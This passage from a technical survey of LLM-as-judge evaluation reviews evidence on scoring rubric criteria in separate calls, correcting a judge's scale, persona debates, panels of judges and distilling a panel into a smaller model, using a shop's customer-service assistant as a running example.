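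Four of the datasets contain dialogue. FED has ratings of single chatbot replies and of whole conversations, and USR has ratings of replies in chats about general topics and in chats where the speakers play characters. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each judge was with separate calls. The last row averages the four datasets, weighted by the number of verdicts.

| Dialogue dataset | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
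|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single replies | −3.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| FED, whole conversations | 0.0 | +2.6 | −3.0 |
| USR, general topics | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| USR, characters | +2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| All four | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

None of the 12 differences is statistically significant, and the averages are all within one point of zero. The datasets are small, so separate calls could still help or hurt a little in particular cases. For example, the 95% interval for DeepSeek on whole conversations runs from 8.9 points worse to 2.6 points better. The conversations are also quite old and casual, so the results may not carry over to customer service, and they may not hold for stronger judges either.

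Separate calls did change many verdicts, however. Luna gave a different verdict in the two set-ups 24% of the time, DeepSeek 23% and Gemini 12%. Some of this is randomness, since repeating the same whole-rubric request on a sample changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. For Luna and DeepSeek, switching set-ups on that sample changed about 10 percentage points more of the verdicts than repeating the request did. For Gemini, the difference was 3.5 points.

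Judges therefore seem to score a criterion differently when they see the other criteria, as the halo argument predicts. But the changes moved verdicts away from the human ratings about as often as towards them. The main runs were eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could also explain some of the changes.

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, includes the other comparison of this kind. Its judge, GLM-4-Plus, rated answers to 300 questions for correctness, completeness and conciseness, either one criterion at a time or all together. People compared pairs of answers of similar length and chose the more correct and complete one. The researchers averaged three measures of agreement, two based on the ranking of systems and one on individual pairs.

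With the paper's title and abstract in the prompt, separate scoring reached an average of 0.841 and joint scoring 0.835. The researchers suggest that separate scoring prevents one unusual score from affecting the others. This may be right, but the difference is only 0.006. In a later test, letting the judges use decimals instead of whole numbers raised the same average by more, about 0.01 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

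Gandhi and colleagues also tried both separate and joint calls when they built their judge of everyday conversation. They chose separate calls because the judge's reasoning was easier to follow and problems were easier to debug, but they gave no agreement figures for the comparison. Easier debugging is a good reason to separate the calls, since a developer who sees that the accuracy call used the wrong policy can fix that call without affecting the judgment of tone.

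These practical benefits may justify the extra cost, which is smaller than the number of calls suggests. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The cost rose less than the number of requests because most of it comes from the verdict and explanation that a judge writes for every criterion in either set-up. The increase was larger for long rubrics, with Gemini costing about 2.5 times as much on whole conversations with ten criteria.

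### Separate agents

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a single judge with a group of specialised ones. RecGPT-V2 recommends products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. It predicts tags for the kinds of item a user may want and writes a short explanation for each recommendation. The old judge rated each output in one step. In the new design, a separate sub-evaluator assesses each quality dimension, and a "senior reviewer" combines their findings into a rating of "Superior", "Average" or "Bad". Any bad finding makes the output "Bad". Otherwise, it is "Superior" if the number of good findings meets a threshold.

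The researchers measured how accurately each design identified the outputs that people had rated "Superior":

| Task | Judge model | One judge | Sub-evaluators and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | GPT-5 mini | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Tags | Qwen3 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Tags | Qwen3, fine-tuned | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Explanations | GPT-5 mini | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Explanations | Qwen3 | 34.2% | 27.6% |
| Explanations | Qwen3, fine-tuned | 68.9% | 70.1% |

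The new design was slightly better in five cases and much worse in the sixth. The gains are so small that confirming them statistically would take a very large test. A rise from 82.1% to 82.5%, for example, would need nearly 80,000 items per judge if the two judges saw different items, or fewer if they saw the same ones. Accuracy can also give an incomplete picture, since GPT-5 mini's accuracy on explanations rose with the new design but its F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.54.

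Fine-tuning raised the single judge's accuracy on explanations from 34% to 69%, while dividing the fine-tuned judge into agents added only 1.2 points. That gain may not come from the agents, since the new design also used a different rule for combining findings and was trained on labels for individual dimensions.

STARe's claimed gain of over 30% and Multi-Agent Verification's low scores on standard benchmarks are just as hard to interpret, because the judges also differ in other ways.

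A specialised agent is most likely to help if it can do something that the single judge can't, such as look up the returns policy. But a single judge with the same access might do just as well. None of the studies in this table isolates the effect of separate agents:

| Study | What differs between the judges | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Tsymboi and colleagues | Checklist, then a grade for each criterion, all in one call | Requests from company applications |
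| *DEER* | Finer criteria, then expert guidance | Research reports |
| *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* | Choice of criteria, and separate grading | Search results |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | One criterion or the whole rubric per call | Nine datasets, four of them dialogue |
| Chen and colleagues | Separate or joint scoring | Questions about research papers |
| *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* | Agents, combination rule and training labels | Product recommendations |

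### Correcting the judge's scale

A split judge may also agree better with people just because its average score is higher. LLM judges often score too low, so a new rubric or a new way of combining scores may make a judge look more accurate without making it any better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

The average squared error of a set of scores has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

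Suppose a judge scores conversations one point too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of half a point. Its root-mean-square error is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 points. Adding one point to every score removes the average error and reduces the root-mean-square error by 55%, to 0.5, but leaves the ranking of the conversations unchanged.

*MELISSA*, a 2025 framework for judging long conversations, suggests that real judges may make errors like this. It divides a conversation into parts, judges them at several levels, and learns from human ratings how to correct the judge's scores, without fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system and rated by experts. The correction alone reduced the error by more than 50%. They conclude that LLM judges have more trouble matching how people use the rating scale than recognising quality.

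The paper's abstract reports no separate gain from dividing the interviews into segments. The large improvement came from the correction, which a holistic judge could also use. There is still a good argument for segments, because an interview can start well and end badly, and a single score doesn't show this. An optional step in which a model audited the scores had mixed results. It often made unnecessary changes to well-calibrated scores, which made them worse.

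After correction, GPT-4o mini also did better than an uncorrected Claude 3.5, and using it would make judging much cheaper. A fairer comparison would correct both models, and Claude 3.5 might then have done better again.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern across 31 criteria, many of them for dialogue. The more the judges underrated a criterion, the further their accuracy fell below a human rater's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. On 12 criteria, the judges were more than 15 percentage points less accurate than a human rater, and on 11 of those 12 they scored at least half a level too low. When the researchers shifted the scores to remove the underrating, the correlation fell to 0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

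Calibration may also explain part of the one clear difference between separate and joint calls. On the learner essays, all the judges were too strict. With the whole rubric in one call, Luna's average error shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05 and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67. Some of their gain in accuracy could have come from scoring more generously overall. In RecGPT-V2, changing the threshold for "Superior" could have a similar effect, because it makes the reviewer stricter or more lenient.

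But calibration can't explain every result in this section. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which of two outputs scores higher, so it can't explain the improvements that Tsymboi and colleagues found in pairwise comparisons. It doesn't affect correlations either, so the drop in *DEER* must have another cause. And in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, the judge scored every search system higher than people did, yet ranked them in almost the same order.

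The shop could test these explanations on a few hundred of its own conversations that people have rated. It would run the judge with a short general prompt, with a detailed rubric in one call, and with the same rubric in separate calls. All three versions should receive the returns policy. The shop would then fit a correction for each version on half of the conversations and compare the versions on the other half. If the detailed rubric does better than the short prompt but separate calls add nothing, the shop can use the rubric in one call, unless it wants separate calls for debugging.

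## Do personas, debate and panels help?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to change agreement with people very little. An evaluator could instead use the extra calls for several judges that all answer the same question, as a panel, in a debate or with different personas. Many studies combine these methods, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Early results were encouraging, but in a more controlled test in 2026, debate usually reduced agreement with people.

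### Debate between personas

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a debate protocol that later studies often use as a baseline. Each agent is a copy of the same model with a different role description, such as a critic or a member of the general public. In the default version, two agents take turns speaking, twice each, and read everything said so far before each turn. A program then averages their final scores, or takes a majority vote if the task is to pick the better of two answers, so the agents don't have to agree.

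For dialogue, they used human ratings of 360 replies from USR, the collection that also supplied some of the data for comparing separate and joint calls. The table shows Spearman correlations with those ratings. Groundedness here means how well a reply uses the background facts supplied with the conversation.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5, one judge | GPT-3.5, debate | GPT-4, one judge | GPT-4, debate |
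|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Engagingness | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Groundedness | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

Debate raised both averages slightly. GPT-4 improved on naturalness and got worse on groundedness, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. With 360 replies, a correlation of about 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.06, so some of these changes may be noise.

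Chan and colleagues also tested whether the personas matter. They had GPT-3.5 compare two answers to each of 80 open-ended questions and checked its choices against the majority vote of three people. A single judge and a pair of agents with identical roles each matched the majority on 43 questions, while two agents with different roles matched it on 48. Chan and colleagues call diverse roles "essential", which is too strong for a difference of five questions. Even if the different roles corrected five verdicts and introduced no errors, a sign test would give p ≈ 0.06. With GPT-4, debate between different roles raised the number of matches only from 49 to 51.

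Accuracy didn't trend upward with more rounds of discussion either. It peaked with three or four roles and fell with five.

### Personas with information behind them

ChatEval's roles were written by hand, and another team might have written a quite different "critic". *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes MAJ-Eval, which derives personas from documents such as research papers. A language model finds the groups of people with a stake in the task and extracts each group's concerns, with supporting passages. It merges similar groups and writes a persona for each concern, including a profession, personality traits and social relationships.

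For the shop, studies of online shopping might suggest two groups of judges. One would represent customers, some wanting a quick answer and others wanting reassurance, and the other would represent staff who handle returns. The judges in each group first score the reply independently, then debate under a moderator and revise their scores. A final agent averages the scores across groups and summarises the comments.

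Chen, Lu and colleagues tested MAJ-Eval on 70 question-and-answer pairs for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research. They report that it agreed with experts more closely than word-overlap metrics, a single LLM judge and ChatEval did. The samples are small, and with 70 items, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.58. The paper also reports the absolute values of correlations, so a judge that ranked the outputs in the wrong order could appear to agree with the experts.

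The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the personas or the debate. The agents' documents describe what parents, teachers or doctors value, so they work partly as a better rubric. A single judge given the same list of concerns might also have improved.

*CINEMETRIC* (2025) applies a related idea to conversational agents. It matches real annotators to film characters by demographic profile and rating behaviour, then has language models judge independently in those roles. The paper reports consistently better agreement with people than an ordinary LLM judge. Unlike a generic "strict critic", these personas are based on how particular people rate, so they seem more promising for the user-experience tier, where people's standards differ.

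### Advocates and jurors

The largest reported gains come from a protocol modelled on a trial. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, compare two answers in four steps:

1. Three advocates for each answer argue in its favour as persuasively as they can.
2. A program combines the arguments into one case for each answer.
3. A judge scores the two cases on a rubric.
4. Five jurors, with personas such as a retired ethics professor and a social worker, read the anonymised transcript and vote. The judge's score breaks ties.

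In a slower version, each answer has one advocate, who argues for it over several rounds and responds to the judge's feedback. The debate ends when the scores settle or the budget runs out. 58% of debates ended by the second round.

All the judges in the table below used GPT-4-Turbo. The numbers in brackets are kappas, and the token counts are averages for MT-Bench.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per evaluation |
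|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72.5% (0.45) | 68.0% (0.42) | 70.3% (0.44) | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% (0.52) | 75.1% (0.49) | 76.5% (0.51) | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% (0.58) | 82.3% (0.55) | 83.9% (0.57) | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% (0.60) | 83.5% (0.57) | 85.2% (0.59) | 4,650 |

Harrasse and colleagues then varied the number of jurors and removed the personas, again on MT-Bench:

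| Jurors | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Five | 81.3% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having more jurors, and a smaller part from the personas. The choice of personas hardly mattered. Sets of five drawn at random from a pool of 50 averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the hand-picked set and 82.7% for generic jurors. This suggests that personas help mainly by making the jurors' answers vary, rather than by adding expertise.

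But the size of these gains is uncertain. One juror without a persona has exactly the same accuracy and kappa as the plain single judge. If that juror was given the debate, the debate added nothing. If it wasn't, the 8.8-point gain from five jurors may include the effect of the debate.

The gain is also surprisingly large for five copies of one model. If each juror were right 72.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time. To reach 81.3%, the copies would have to make quite different mistakes, even though they read the same transcript.

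The breakdown by task type doesn't fit the total either. With personas, D3 scored 80.6% on objective tasks and 80.9% on subjective ones, but 85.1% overall, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The figures may come from different samples, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Someone else should confirm the results before the shop pays for about four times as many tokens.

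Advocates could also be risky for a shop. One advocate would have to make the best possible case for A's promise of 60 days, and jurors without the returns policy might find it more convincing than the case for B's "30 days".

Yu adds that an LLM judge tends to favour arguments from an agent of its own model family, which could bias a debate between different models.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

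*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which kept the rubric, scale and model fixed and changed only how the judges worked. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 with 4 to 27 billion parameters, scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

In the main debate, one agent was told to assume that the text was flawed, and the other was told to be generous. Each first scored the text alone. Over four more rounds, each saw the other's latest scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of the two agents' scores.

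The other set-ups each changed one part of this design. The table gives averages over the six models, where "error" means root-mean-square error.

| Set-up | Essays: error | Essays: correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
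| Debate, both neutral | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Same debate, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The strict–lenient debate was worse than one judge on both measures and both kinds of text. Its scores were too low because the lenient agent didn't balance the strict one. On essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below people on average, and the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 above them. Averaging the two would have given scores about 0.33 too low, but after the debate they were 0.59 too low, evidently because the strict agent won more of the arguments.

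The agents' agreement with each other was therefore misleading. Qwen3.5-9B's two agents began a point apart on essays and nearly agreed after one exchange, but their scores were well below the human ratings. Song and colleagues also hid the agents' scores from each other to test whether they were anchoring on them. This left the agents further apart and increased the error, so anchoring doesn't seem to be the main problem.

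Song and colleagues blame the strict role more than the interaction. The errors fit this explanation, since the strict judge had large errors even without a debate, while two neutral agents came much closer to the single judge. The correlations on essays fit it less well. The strict role alone barely changed them, but the neutral debate lowered the average from 0.504 to 0.451, mostly because of the two smaller Gemma models. The strict role seems mainly to shift the scores, while the interaction can also make the ranking worse, at least for some models.

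When a judge's scores are too high or too low on average, they are easy to correct with some human ratings. GPT-4o mini's error on essays rose from 0.52 with one judge to 1.21 with the strict–lenient debate. The debate's scores averaged about one point too low, and correcting for that would reduce the error to roughly 0.6. But the model's correlation with human ratings also fell from 0.52 to 0.32, and adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the correlation.

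The results also varied a lot between models. Debate had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B's error on essays and reduced Gemma 3 12B's error on summaries. Without GPT-4o mini, the average error on summaries would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.64. Qwen3.5-27B did better on both essays and summaries with a neutral debate than alone. None of the four tested combinations that gave the two roles to different models beat the best single judge.

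This is good evidence against pairing a strict persona with a lenient one, but it is less informative about other designs. Neither dataset contains dialogue, and the models are much weaker than today's best. The two personas also differ in severity, while the tiers of the phone framework differ in what they check.

Debate can also take place within a single criterion, as in *M-MAD* (2025), where Feng, Su and colleagues separate the criteria for machine translation and hold a debate on each. They report significant improvements, but these may not carry over to judging user experience, because translation errors are usually easier to point to than a cold tone. He and colleagues also found that multi-agent methods were not consistently better than simpler judges on software.

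### Panels and debate without human ratings

Feng and colleagues compared panels and debates in their tests of judges' consistency. The table shows how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The easy pairs come from models of different ability, and the hard pairs from a single model.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
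| Panel of those three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of those three | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with ChatEval | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B with ChatEval | 26.1% | 51.8% |

The panels were slightly more consistent than their best members. ChatEval made the judges less consistent in three of four cases, and changing its roles, number of rounds or speaking order didn't make it as consistent as a single judge. The exception, Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, is doubtful because the paper's main results give that model 41.3% on the same set when it judges alone, and debate would be worse than that figure too.

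These measures involve no human ratings. Across 13 models, more consistent judges also made fewer errors on a benchmark with known answers. Consistency is therefore a useful clue when choosing a model, but it doesn't show that a panel's verdicts are closer to people's.

### Why adding judges soon stops helping

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing software designs, provides a direct comparison with people. Three models from different companies each judge every criterion three times, which gives nine verdicts. Two human reviewers labelled 852 of these criteria independently:

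| Comparison | With reviewer 1 | With reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% |

A single judgment agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. Voting across nine judgments raised this by only about one percentage point. There was little room to improve, since the two reviewers agreed with each other on just 89.6% of criteria. The judges also made similar errors, which limits how much voting can help.

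The effect of similar errors is easiest to calculate for averaged scores. Suppose each of n judges has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6 independent judges. However many judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/r:

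| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The published figures for *SLR-Eval* allow a rough estimate of r. One judgment differed from a reviewer on 10.1% of criteria, and two judgments differed from each other on 5.9%. Because the verdicts are yes or no, two judgments differ only when exactly one of them matches the reviewer. Both therefore differed from the reviewer on about 10.1 − 5.9/2 = 7.1% of criteria, which gives

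r ≈ (0.071 − 0.101²) / (0.101 × 0.899) ≈ 0.67

At that correlation, nine judgments count as about 1.4 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because the two percentages come from different samples and because a reviewer's mistake makes every judge appear wrong at once. The formula is only a guide here, since votes don't behave exactly like averages.

A panel also can't remove an error that its members make in the same direction. On the criteria where both human reviewers agreed, the *SLR-Eval* panel differed from them 32 times, each time withholding credit that both had given. For the judge in the earlier example that scored one point too low, correcting the scale reduced the error from 1.12 points to 0.5, but averaging nine such judges, with a correlation of 0.6 between their other errors, would reduce it only to 1.08.

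A few judges with different weaknesses are therefore more useful than many similar ones. Repeating the same prompt mainly removes random variation, and models from different companies may still share errors. *MAPLE* (2026) combines a panel with separate criteria, gives more weight to reliable judges and important criteria, and reports better agreement with people than its baselines. Weighting can limit the effect of one poor judge, but it can't make up for information that all the judges lack, such as a returns policy.

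### Training one judge to reproduce a panel

If a panel does help, the shop may not need to run it on every conversation. It can run the panel once on a large sample and train a smaller model to reproduce the results, a process called distillation. For pairwise comparisons, the training can minimise

L = −[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of the panel that prefers assistant B, and p is the probability the small model gives B. The loss is lowest when p equals q. If six of nine judges prefer B, the small model learns to give B a probability of about 0.67, so it also learns which conversations divide the panel.

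At the price Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra, nine judgments on each of 10,000 training conversations would cost about $1,100. Running the same panel on all 50,000 of Lowe's daily conversations would cost nearly $5,500 a day. Harrasse and colleagues suggest distilling their debates by training a model on the results, but they haven't tested it.

The small model would also learn the panel's shared errors. Feng and colleagues found that five of six judges trained on preference data were more consistent on hard pairs than the models they started from. The sixth became less consistent, which they attribute to biases in its training data. The shop should therefore test the small model against human ratings as well as the panel, and use some of those ratings to correct the model's scale.

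Distillation suits the experience tier better than the correctness tier. A small model can learn to recognize a curt reply, but if it also learns that the return period is 30 days, it will keep marking "30 days" as correct after the shop changes its policy.
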